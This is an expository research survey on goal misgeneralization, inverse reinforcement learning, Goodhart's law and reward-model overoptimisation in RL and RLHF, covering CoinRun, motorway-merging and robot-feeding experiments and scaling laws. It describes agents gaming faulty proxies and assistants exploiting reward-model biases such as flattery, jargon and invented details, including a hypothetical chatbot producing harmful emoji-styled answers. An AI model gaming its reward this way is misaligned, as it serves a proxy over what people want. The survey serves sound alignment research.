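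Shah and colleagues found one clear example of a system learning the wrong goal in an agent that other researchers had built for a different purpose. The agent earned reward by visiting coloured spheres in the right order, and it often trained alongside a bot that knew the order. When Shah's team paired it with a bot that always chose a wrong sphere, the agent followed that bot and scored far worse than it would have by moving at random, even though its observations included the penalties it was receiving. The team designed many of their other examples to produce this effect, and they acknowledge that such examples provide little evidence of how common it is in practice.

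### More examples or more varied ones

When Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment, they made nearly 100 million levels available for training, about a thousand times as many as Langosco's team had used. The coin was still always at the end in training, and the agent again ignored it when it was elsewhere. They then trained an agent with the coin placed at random within the last fifth of each level. This agent collected coins anywhere in a level, although four fifths of the possible positions had never held a coin in training.

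About 2,000 levels with a moved coin (two per cent of 100,000) did more to teach one team's agents to seek the coin than 100 million levels with a fixed coin did for the other team's. The teams used different training algorithms, so the comparison isn't exact, but the gap exists because levels with the coin at the end reward seeking the coin and running to the end equally, however many levels there are. CoinRun's levels already varied a great deal in layout and obstacles, which made the agents skilful but didn't affect which of the two rules they learned.

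Training can also go wrong when the data contains some evidence against the unintended rule. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent gained a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught it, and it could pick up shields for protection. Agents trained in episodes of 25 steps nearly always had monsters nearby, so shields were usually worth collecting. In episodes of 200 steps, these agents kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, so they gathered fewer apples. At least three billion steps of training did not prevent this, but lengthening the training episodes to 100 steps did, because the agents then experienced a world without monsters.

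Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a little evidence may not be enough. Call a level *distinguishing* if pursuing the unintended goal there costs the agent reward, and let $\alpha$ be the share of such levels in training. If the total reward in a level runs from 0 to 1, an agent that always pursues the unintended goal loses nothing in the other levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level. Its average loss is therefore at most $\alpha$. Training never reaches the exact optimum, so suppose it stops within $\varepsilon$ of it. When

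$$\alpha \le \varepsilon$$

the unintended goal is good enough to survive. The theorem says that this outcome is possible, while the inductive bias determines whether it happens. The number of levels does not appear in the condition. Volume can help only indirectly, if longer training reduces $\varepsilon$.

In one set of experiments, agents controlled a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. When the cheese was usually in one corner, ordinary training produced agents that headed for the corner unless about 10% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. When the cheese was usually on a dish, placing it elsewhere in 1% of levels was enough to prevent the same kind of mistake, and training for much longer made the agents only slightly more robust.

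Designers can easily add the right kind of variety to training data once they know what to vary. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in training had shown whether colour or shape mattered, and a designer might not have thought to ask. Shah and colleagues note that many features of the world stay fixed throughout training. They give the example of an assistant that learns to arrange a user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic and keeps booking restaurants during it.

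### Searching for the missing cases

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried to find the informative levels automatically. In their method, a second program chooses training levels where the agent has high *regret*, the gap between the reward it gets and the best it could have got. A mouse that always runs to the corner has high regret on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so the program should pick those levels often. They prove that if training brings an agent's worst-case regret within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, the agent's reward will be within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible on any mixture of the available levels.

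In the corner maze, all versions of the method worked when 1% of the underlying levels were distinguishing. The strongest version worked in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000. However, it calculated the best possible reward exactly, which is rarely feasible outside small games. In a task where the agent had to collect keys and open chests, one version that estimated the best reward from experience did worse than ordinary training. The method also depends on the reward being correct in the rare levels it finds, and it can't choose a level that its generator can't produce.

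Shah and colleagues discuss another proposal: keep several models that fit the data and ask a person whenever they disagree. This suits the image classifiers, because pairs of ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 25% of ordinary images and 51% of images showing the same kinds of object in unfamiliar settings and from unfamiliar viewpoints. It would not have helped much in CoinRun, where Langosco's agents behaved the same way whatever their random seed. They would all have walked past the coin, so no disagreement would have prompted a question to a person.

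*CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that kept learning in levels where the coin had moved, without receiving any reward information there, and reports that it generalised to the correct goal. An agent can learn from these unlabelled levels that the coin and the end of the level are separate, but not which one the designers care about, so that preference has to come from the design of the method.

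### Inferring a goal from behaviour

Designers who doubt they can write down a reward sometimes try to infer one from what people do, a method called *inverse reinforcement learning*. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out the full set of reward functions under which a given way of behaving is optimal. The set always includes a reward of zero for everything, because all actions are then equally good. Choosing a sensible reward from this set was a central difficulty for all three of their algorithms.

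Shah and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a user, Alice, who dislikes stopovers above all, and also dislikes night flights and high prices. Twice she chooses the only non-stop flight, which leaves at night. Weights of −5 for a stop, −3 for a night flight and −1 for each unit of price predict both choices, but so do weights of −5, +2 and +1. Given two non-stop flights, an assistant using the second set would book the expensive one at night. A thousand more choices like the first two would still fit both sets of weights, but a single choice between a cheap daytime flight and an expensive night flight, both non-stop, would rule one out.

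More varied data can resolve this kind of ambiguity, much as it did in CoinRun. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that people are noisily rational, meaning they choose better actions more often but not always. This makes their behaviour more informative, because how often they pick the better option shows how much better it is. For example, picking it 73% of the time implies a gap of one point on the Bradley–Terry scale, whereas a perfectly rational person would pick it every time, however small the gap. Cao and colleagues show that observing a noisily rational person in sufficiently different environments, or with two different degrees of patience about future rewards, can resolve the remaining ambiguity.

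*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a recent result that the reward can also be identified exactly if the observer already knows some way of behaving whose expected reward is zero in every situation. The paper also notes that a learner imitating an expert can match the expert's results on every feature that matters and still not know how much the expert values each one.

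Developers face the same ambiguity when they test an AI system to find out what it will do. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the analysis from an agent's rewards to its whole model of the world, and examines which actions remain possible in a new situation given everything observed. Someone who had watched the CoinRun agents only in their training levels could not have ruled out either rule.

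### Separating goals from mistakes

The results so far assume we know how people turn what they want into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person with a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, biases and errors. An observer sees only the policy, $\pi = p(R)$. They assume the observer knows $\pi$ perfectly in every situation, which rules out a shortage of data.

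Every reward function is then compatible with the behaviour, because the planner might ignore the reward and produce $\pi$ regardless. Scientists usually deal with this sort of problem by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, and consider three absurd explanations:

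- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces $\pi$ whatever the reward is.
- The person wants, at every moment, to do exactly what $\pi$ does, and plans perfectly.
- The person wants, at every moment, to avoid doing what $\pi$ does, and plans as badly as possible.

A program for any of these absurd explanations needs only a few lines on top of a program for $\pi$. No explanation can be much shorter than $\pi$, because running its planner on its reward function produces $\pi$. The absurd explanations are therefore among the simplest. A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it would have to state how strong each human bias is in each circumstance, for instance why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann support this step with qualitative arguments and call it a conjecture.

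A second result doesn't need the conjecture. For any planner $p$, define $-p$ as the planner that does with $R$ what $p$ would do with $-R$. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

Someone who plays chess moderately well may want to win but make some mistakes, or may want to lose but consistently plan against that wish. Both explanations predict every move of every game, and written as programs, they differ by little more than two minus signs.

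A program's length depends on the programming language. Someone could even invent a language in which the true explanation is a single character, but only if they already knew that explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that length depends on the language, and they restrict their claim to languages that can express simple operations briefly.

Assuming that people are at least somewhat rational is not enough to identify what they want. Suppose an observer assumes only that people get more of what they want than they would by acting at random. This rules out the person who wants nothing, the person who plans as badly as possible and the chess player who wants to lose. It does not rule out the perfect planner who wants to do exactly what $\pi$ does. On that explanation nobody ever makes a mistake, so an assistant that adopted it would help people repeat their worst habits.

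Noisy rationality allows for mistakes, provided that they are random. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) notes that the three standard models of behaviour in inverse reinforcement learning all make roughly this assumption, and that all three will be wrong in most real situations. Suppose someone who is trying to eat less salt buys crisps instead of fruit on 80% of shopping trips. A noisily rational model infers a preference for crisps of $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.39 points, and data from more trips only makes that estimate more precise. A model with a term for temptation can fit the same purchases with a preference for fruit.

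A shopping list from the day before would be a different kind of evidence, but someone would still have to decide that the list reflects what the shopper wants and the purchase is a lapse, rather than the reverse. Armstrong and Mindermann call such decisions *normative assumptions*. They point out that people often agree about one another's wishes and mistakes, which suggests that people share many of these assumptions. They hope that a minimal set would allow data to supply the rest.

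Accounting for bias in human feedback can help when researchers already know what the bias is. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) reviews earlier work in which building known biases into the model of the human often improved learning. It also warns that if a designer gives less weight to every response in a situation that tends to provoke a bias, the responses of people who avoided the bias lose weight too.

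## Why do errors in an objective appear outside the training distribution?

A company trains its reward model on raters' judgments of answers that its assistant already gives. It then trains the assistant towards the answers that the reward model scores highest. These are often unlike the answers that raters judged, and some score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them.

### Selecting for error

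Suppose the company has 1,000 candidate answers to a question. Each has a true value that nobody can see and a proxy score equal to that value plus an error. The values and errors are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution, so the average value is 0 and the proxy is right on average.

The scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning answer scores about 4.6. Values and errors vary equally, so on average the winner's true value and its error each contribute half of that score, or about 2.3.

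Choosing by proxy still helped, but the winner's true value was 2.3, while a company that could see the true values would have found an answer worth 3.2. With a million candidates, the winner scores about 6.9 and has a true value of 3.4. If the errors come from having too few ratings, collecting more also helps. Halving the variance of the errors raises the winner's true value from 2.3 to 2.6. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, an error that is the same for every answer does no harm.

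A fitted reward model is usually more accurate on some answers than on others. Suppose 990 of the answers resemble those that raters judged, and their errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. The other ten are in a style that no rater saw, and their errors have a standard deviation of 5. Across all 1,000 answers, the typical (root-mean-square) error is 0.51, about half what it was before. But one of the ten unfamiliar answers wins about 95% of the time, and the winner's true value averages about 0.5. If the company throws out those ten answers, that average rises to 3.2. More ratings of familiar answers would make almost no difference, because the errors on those are already small.

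The KL penalty counteracts this, since unfamiliar answers are improbable under the reference model. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers:

| Answer | Probability before training | True acceptability | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Before training, acceptability averages 0.74. At the optimum for a penalty strength $\lambda$ of 0.04, the assistant has mostly switched from answer B to answer A, and acceptability averages 0.86. At the optimum for $\lambda = 0.004$, it mostly gives answer C, and the average drops to 0.47. The proxy reward rises throughout, so this drop is overoptimisation.

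### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four forms:

- Regressional: choosing a high score also selects for error, as with the 1,000 answers.
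- Extremal: a high score leads to unusual cases where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds.
- Causal: acting to raise the proxy breaks its connection with the goal.
- Adversarial: someone with different goals exploits the proxy, like the people in colonial India who supposedly bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length to illustrate the causal form. Informative answers may be longer and better, but lengthening an answer doesn't make it more informative.

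More data helps with some of these forms more than others. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the regressional form the easiest to handle, because a designer who knows how noisy the proxy is can discount the score. In the example with 1,000 answers, halving the score gives the company a realistic estimate of the winner's value, although the same answer still wins. The extremal form is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply. Manheim and Garrabrant trace some extremal failures to having too few observations to find the true relationship, but the missing observations may all lie in the region that optimisation has not yet reached. The causal form calls for an experiment, such as padding existing answers to see whether they improve.

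### When errors have heavy tails

When the errors were normally distributed, searching through more answers kept finding better ones. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that more searching can stop finding better answers if the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of larger errors falls more slowly than under any exponential distribution.

Student's t with three degrees of freedom is a heavy-tailed distribution with a variance of 3. The table shows the winner's average true value when true values are still standard normal.

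| Distribution of errors | 1,000 answers | 1,000,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, variance 1 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Normal, variance 3 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Student's t, variance 3 | 0.35 | 0.03 |

When errors are heavy-tailed, a very high score most likely comes from one very large error on an answer of ordinary quality. As the company searches more answers, that error grows and the score becomes a weaker indicator of value. In the limit, the top-scoring answer is no better on average than one picked at random.

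A KL penalty does not prevent this. Suppose scores before training follow the same t distribution, and the trained assistant gives an answer scoring above 10,000 once in a thousand replies. These answers alone add at least 10 points to the average score. Although such answers were extremely rare before training, the KL divergence is only about 0.02 because the assistant's other replies hardly change. If scores before training followed a standard normal distribution, raising the average by 10 points would require a KL divergence of at least 50.

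Kwa and colleagues prove that when scores are heavy-tailed, some policy can achieve any average score at any nonzero KL divergence from the starting model, however small. This holds whether or not errors are independent of true value. If true value is light-tailed, such a policy is barely better than the starting model. They prove only that these policies exist, so training might find a different one.

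They also prove that if errors and values are both light-tailed, values have no upper limit, and errors are independent of values, then true value grows without limit as the designers relax the penalty. This result requires independence. In one of their examples, errors average zero at every level of true value, but only answers with values between −1 and 1 have any error. When the spread of those errors is large enough, nearly all the highest scores go to answers with a true value of no more than 1, however many answers the company searches.

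In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) construct a worse case, in which large errors tend to occur on answers with little true value. Selecting answers with high proxy scores then drives the average true value towards the lowest possible level, below that of a random choice.

Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open reward models on tens of thousands of token sequences to see which case applies in practice. Most of the distributions looked light-tailed, though one was ambiguous. They also searched for sequences with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring one in 1% of replies would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13. They suggest that the overoptimisation other researchers have measured comes from errors that depend on true value. Better search methods might still find heavy tails.

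Designers can cap rewards to avoid heavy tails, but a cap can introduce a new fault. If a trading system's rewards are capped, for example, a ruinous loss may score no worse than a large one. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that picking the best of $n$ sampled answers avoids the severe failure for a class of heavy-tailed rewards, because the expected score can grow only as a power of $\log n$. That class excludes power laws such as the t distribution in the table.

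### When low error is not enough

In ordinary supervised learning, a model that does well on enough training examples will probably do well on new examples from the same distribution. Optimising a learned reward changes the distribution, so a reward model can have a low average error on its training data while the policy that maximises it has high regret. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2025) calls this an *error-regret mismatch*. It scales regret from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst.

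They call a data distribution safe if every reward model with an average error of at most $\varepsilon$ on it leads to a policy with regret below some limit $L$. If the data gives every possible action in every situation some probability, a small enough $\varepsilon$ always makes it safe. The guarantee holds when

$$\varepsilon < \frac{k}{\sqrt2}\; p_{\min}\, L$$

where $p_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarest combination of situation and action, and $k$ is a number no greater than 1 that depends on the task. No guarantee of this form could allow an $\varepsilon$ more than $\sqrt2$ times larger. If the rarest combination appears once in a million examples and the designers accept a regret of 0.1, the average error has to be below one ten-millionth of the reward's range.

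More data can reduce estimation error, but slowly. If the average error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, reducing it from 1% to 0.001% takes a million times as much data. If the labels have a systematic error, the average error may never get that low.

For a fixed $\varepsilon$, the result depends on which cases the data covers. Fluri and colleagues consider a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. Raters have given low scores to harmful answers in ordinary prose, but the data contains hardly any harmful answers with a cat emoji in place of every space. The reward model could score such answers far too highly without noticeably raising its average error, and the chatbot could then learn to produce them.

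If there are enough such styles, no data distribution is safe. Suppose there are 100 non-overlapping harmful styles and the reward model is allowed an average error of 1%. No matter how the company divides its data, at least one style makes up no more than 1% of it, so the reward model could be completely wrong about that style and still meet the limit. A KL penalty does not remove the problem if every question has a bad answer that is sufficiently improbable under the reference model.

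These worst-case results prove that a harmful reward model could fit the data, and they assume that training then finds the policy that maximises that model's reward. Fluri and colleagues note that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and they leave open how many of the failures seen in practice have this cause.

### Rewards that look right until a robot uses them

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the mismatch in simulated robots. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, they generated comparisons from a known true reward, fitted a reward model to them, and trained robots using that model. They use the term *reward misidentification* for cases where a learned reward does well on held-out comparisons but produces poor behaviour.

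With 52,326 comparisons, the reward models predicted at least 92% of held-out preferences correctly in all three main tasks:

| Task | Correct predictions | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the examples showed the spoon approaching from in front of the patient's face. The reward model learned to give higher scores as the spoon moved further in that direction, so the scores kept rising when the spoon went past the mouth and behind the head. In all three tasks, the reward models scored the failing robots above the successful ones, so poor optimisation did not cause the failures.

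More data helped much more on some tasks than on others. Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised success at feeding from 6% to 60%, but at scratching only from 0% to 1%. In a simpler running task, whose true reward depended almost entirely on speed, 7,140 comparisons were enough for the learned reward to stop favouring the worse policy.

Tien and colleagues also tested labels from simulated raters who made mistakes, mostly when two attempts were nearly equal. To compare the resulting rewards with the true one, they used a distance called EPIC. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* introduced this measure, which compares two rewards over a chosen set of cases without training a policy. A distance of zero means that they are equivalent there. In the feeding task, the distances from the true reward were:

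| Labels | On the data used for fitting | On the data reached in training |
|---|---|---|
| With mistakes | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| Without mistakes | 0.165 | 0.130 |

The reward learned from noisy labels was more accurate on the cases used to fit it but less accurate on the cases the robot later reached. Comparing the two rewards on the original data would therefore have led to choosing the wrong one. The differences are modest and come from one task with three training runs, but enlarging the reward model produced the same reversal.

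In a related test, about 3% of the labels were wrong, and enlarging the dataset from 7,140 to 52,326 comparisons seemed to make the robot's behaviour worse. Penalizing the robot for leaving the training data also failed. Tien and colleagues suggest collecting new comparisons as the robot learns, so that the labels cover the situations it encounters.

### Features missing from the objective

Sometimes the reward model's inputs leave out something that matters. When Tien and colleagues removed the food's location from those inputs, a robot feeding a patient brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food, and its success rate fell from 97% to 4%. More comparisons of spoon positions would not have helped, because they contain no information about where the food went.

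In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) analyse what happens when an objective omits something people value. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The objective includes only some of these attributes, and a machine keeps improving it as far as it can. They prove that if the machine settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum, because any resources spent on it could have gone to an attribute the objective includes.

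Their example is a system that recommends content. People value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally, but the objective includes only revenue and engagement. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Suppose the amounts start at 1, 3, 6 and 6, in that order, and cannot fall below zero. The total value is 16, of which the objective counts 4. If the system reaches 5 of each, the total rises to 20. The objective is highest when revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero. By then the total has fallen to 14.1, while the objective has kept rising.

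The loss can be arbitrarily large if two further conditions hold: pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. The theorem also assumes unlimited optimisation and a fixed objective. If the machine can hold the omitted attributes constant, any gain on its objective is a real gain, though this is hard to arrange when nobody has listed those attributes. Another remedy is for people to keep revising the objective, but measuring revenue more precisely would not help.

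Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider an agent that knows its environment and perfectly maximises a fixed objective that scores only outcomes. They assume that maximising an arbitrary objective is usually far worse than acting at random. Under these conditions, designers would need to supply a prohibitive number of bits of information about what they want to make the objective safe. The verdict in a comparison carries at most one bit, so a million comparisons supply at most a million bits. More data would help in principle, but a practical amount would not be enough. Limiting the agent's abilities to the right degree avoids catastrophe and still produces useful results.

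### More capable agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested how an agent's capability affects its behaviour under a faulty reward. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID, managing blood glucose and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents of different sizes, in some cases varying the number of parameters ten-thousandfold. In five of the nine cases, more capable agents did worse on the true reward, and in four of those five their behaviour changed abruptly at some size.

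In one traffic task, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Smaller agents merged their cars, which slightly slowed the traffic already on the motorway. Larger agents stopped their cars on the slip road so that the more numerous cars on the motorway could keep moving. This raised average speed, but it also raised average journey time because the stopped cars never completed their journeys.

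In that task, the proxy and the true reward were negatively correlated, so a check on ordinary driving might have exposed the fault. In most of the other tasks the correlation was positive, but some agents still exploited the proxy. Longer training had a similar effect in one version of Riverraid: both rewards rose at first, but then the true reward fell.

A faulty reward did not always cause harm. In another version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger agents flew better and survived longer, so they also scored more points. Whether some results count as failures depends on how one defines the true reward. In the glucose task, larger agents reduced patients' medical risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because they defined the true reward as minimising cost.

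Because the changes are abrupt, it may not be possible to predict them from results with smaller agents. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a smaller agent that people had already judged acceptable. Each detector they reported worked well on some tasks but did little better than chance on at least one other.

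## How much does more feedback data help against a flawed reward?

A company whose assistant has overoptimised a reward model can buy more comparisons and use them to fit a better reward model. To measure how much that helps, it would need new human judgements of the assistant's answers at many points in training and for many dataset sizes. That is expensive, so researchers have mostly used a large reward model in place of people.

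### A reward model in place of raters

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI, was the first paper to carefully measure overoptimisation, which was already a familiar problem. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, treated its scores as the truth, and called it the "gold" model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the preferred one. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels to serve as proxies.

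The team then optimised a language model against each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, which generates $n$ answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fit the gain in gold score:

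$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, $\alpha$ is the rate of early improvement and $\beta$ is how quickly further optimisation reduces it. Under the best-of-$n$ formula, the gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and falls to zero at twice that distance. The team chose this formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

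*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Correcting for length did not prevent overoptimisation in these methods and may have made it worse.

More labels gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a loss of $\ln 2$, or 0.693. Repeating the same labels helped much less than adding new ones. One pass over 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.686 and four passes reduced it to 0.684, while a single pass over 8,000 reduced it to 0.655.

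Gao and colleagues also estimated the effect of collecting comparisons of the assistant's current answers and refitting the reward model $k$ times during training. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in each round and the distances add up, the final gain is larger by $\beta d \log k$. The new comparisons would then offset the $\beta$ term, which they attribute mostly to answers outside the reward model's training distribution. They did not test this estimate, and they found no clean formula for how $\alpha$ and $\beta$ change with the amount of data.

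### A ceiling on what comparisons can buy

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied a formula for data. In their model, every answer an assistant could give has a true reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each answer has a probability $p$ of being relevant to a given question. The company collects $M$ comparisons, choosing the pairs without knowing the rewards or which question will come up. It starts with an assistant that ignores reward when choosing among relevant answers, so its average reward is $\mu$. The company can then use the comparisons however it likes, as long as the average KL divergence from the starting assistant is at most $K$. The gain $\Delta$ in average true reward satisfies

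$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof has two halves, one for each quantity inside the minimum.

The first half would hold even if the company knew every reward. Under the starting assistant, the reward $R$ of the chosen answer is normal, so the average of $e^{t(R-\mu)}$ is $e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$ for any positive $t$. (If no answer is relevant, the assistant falls back on one worth exactly $\mu$, which only lowers this average.) A standard inequality limits how much a change of distribution can raise an average: the new average of any quantity $f$ is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the old average of $e^f$. With $f = t(R-\mu)$, this gives

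$$t\Delta \le K + \tfrac12 t^2\sigma^2$$

Dividing by $t$ and choosing the best value, $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, gives $\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The second half concerns the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers. The company has no information about the reward of any other answer, so choosing one gains nothing on average. At best, it finds the best relevant answer among those it compared, which include at most $2pM$ relevant answers on average. Let $Z$ be the amount by which the best one's reward exceeds $\mu$, or zero if none does. Then $e^{tZ}$ is at most 1 plus the sum of $e^{t(R_i-\mu)}$ over these relevant answers, and its average is at most $(1+2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$. Because the exponential of an average never exceeds the average of the exponential, the average of $Z$ satisfies the same inequality as before, with $\log(1+2pM)$ in place of $K$.

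The logarithm makes extra data much less valuable as the dataset grows. With $\sigma = 1$, $p = 0.01$ and no limit on $K$, the ceilings are:

| Comparisons | Relevant answers compared, at most | Highest possible gain | KL budget needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 4.5 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 20,000,000 | 5.8 | 16.8 |

The last column shows how hard to optimise. Best-of-$n$ sampling reaches a KL divergence of 3.0 at $n = 56$ and 9.9 at an $n$ of about 54,000. A company with a thousand comparisons cannot raise its ceiling by optimising much beyond 3.0, and doing so risks overoptimisation. If it has a million comparisons but stops at 3.0, its ceiling is still only about 2.4.

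Aouad and colleagues also prove that a company can achieve gains of the same order. Their method ranks about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers by comparing every pair. If $K$ is not binding, the gain comes within a factor of $\sqrt2$ of the ceiling as $M$ grows. The gap is wider for datasets of ordinary size. A million comparisons are enough to rank 1,414 answers, but only about 14 of those are relevant to a given question, and the best of 14 is on average only 1.7 above the mean. Random mistakes in the labels don't change the form of the law, although it may take more comparisons to emerge.

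### Testing the law

To test the law, the team used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They generated 600 answers to each of 1,000 questions and paired them off, giving 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these, then used best-of-$n$ sampling on 128 new questions and recorded the highest average gold score for each proxy.

With error-free labels, a curve of the form $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks. For the smallest proxy, it explained 99.2%, compared with 80.3% for growth with $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for growth in proportion to $M$. Growth with $\log M$ explained 99.0%, too close to tell the two apart for that proxy, but $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit the larger proxies better. With random mistakes in about a third of the labels, the $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve explained around 95% to 96% of the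 variation.

On any curve of this form, half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons comes by about 10,000. Gaining as much again would take about 1.2 billion. The peaks are also better than a company could expect to reach, because the team used the gold scores to find the best $n$, while a company without a gold model has to guess when to stop. The team leaves tests with human preferences, and with a model trained on the reward, to future work.

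### When the labels have a bias

In both experiments, the gold model labels the comparisons and scores the results. Its labels are correct by construction, so the experiments measure estimation error but not misspecification. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, since real labels can differ from what people want.

One of their examples illustrates the difference. They asked a language model what is full of holes but still holds water. Of 10 answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and its gold score was 0.48. Of 100 answers, the top one was a tornado, which had a higher proxy score than the sponge but a gold score of −0.34. More labels from the gold model could correct that error. But of 30,000 answers, the top one was a pothole, and its gold score was 0.55, higher than the sponge's. More labels from the gold model would only train the proxy to score the pothole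 above the sponge.

The proof of the ceiling extends to a simple kind of bias. Suppose raters reward the sum of an answer's quality and an irrelevant feature, and that the two are independent, normally distributed and equally variable. The correlation between what raters reward and quality is then about 0.71, and the ceiling on the gain in quality is multiplied by the same factor. In the example above, a million comparisons now allow a gain of at most 3.1 instead of 4.5, which is the ceiling for about 7,000 correct comparisons. More comparisons raise the ceiling, but it remains 0.71 times what it would be without the bias. If the correlation is negative for some type of question, learning the raters' preferences more accurately makes the answers to those questions worse.

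### Fluff, jargon and other shortcuts

Current reward models have many such biases. Lamparth and colleagues list biases towards overconfidence, agreement with the user, redundant whitespace and invented supporting details, as well as a bias from the order in which answers appear. Fein and colleagues warn that a reward model may also favour the writing style of the model it was built from, which would inflate the scores of an assistant built from the same model.

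Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, traced several biases to the training data. They studied five features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model write two versions of an answer that differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair. The team then tested four reward models, all trained on the same set of roughly 80,000 comparisons.

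On average, the reward models chose differently from the majority of people on 39.4% of pairs, and on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness. Across the five features, people were slightly less likely to choose the response with more of the feature (average correlation −0.12), while the reward models were more likely to choose it (+0.36).

The labels in the training data were only slightly skewed. When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, people chose it 54.4% of the time. When only one used list formatting, they chose it 65.5% of the time. In ordinary data these features appear alongside others, so an answer with jargon may have won because it was more accurate. A reward model that learns to credit the jargon fits those comparisons well but misjudges pairs that differ only in jargon. This is partly underspecification, which different examples can help with.

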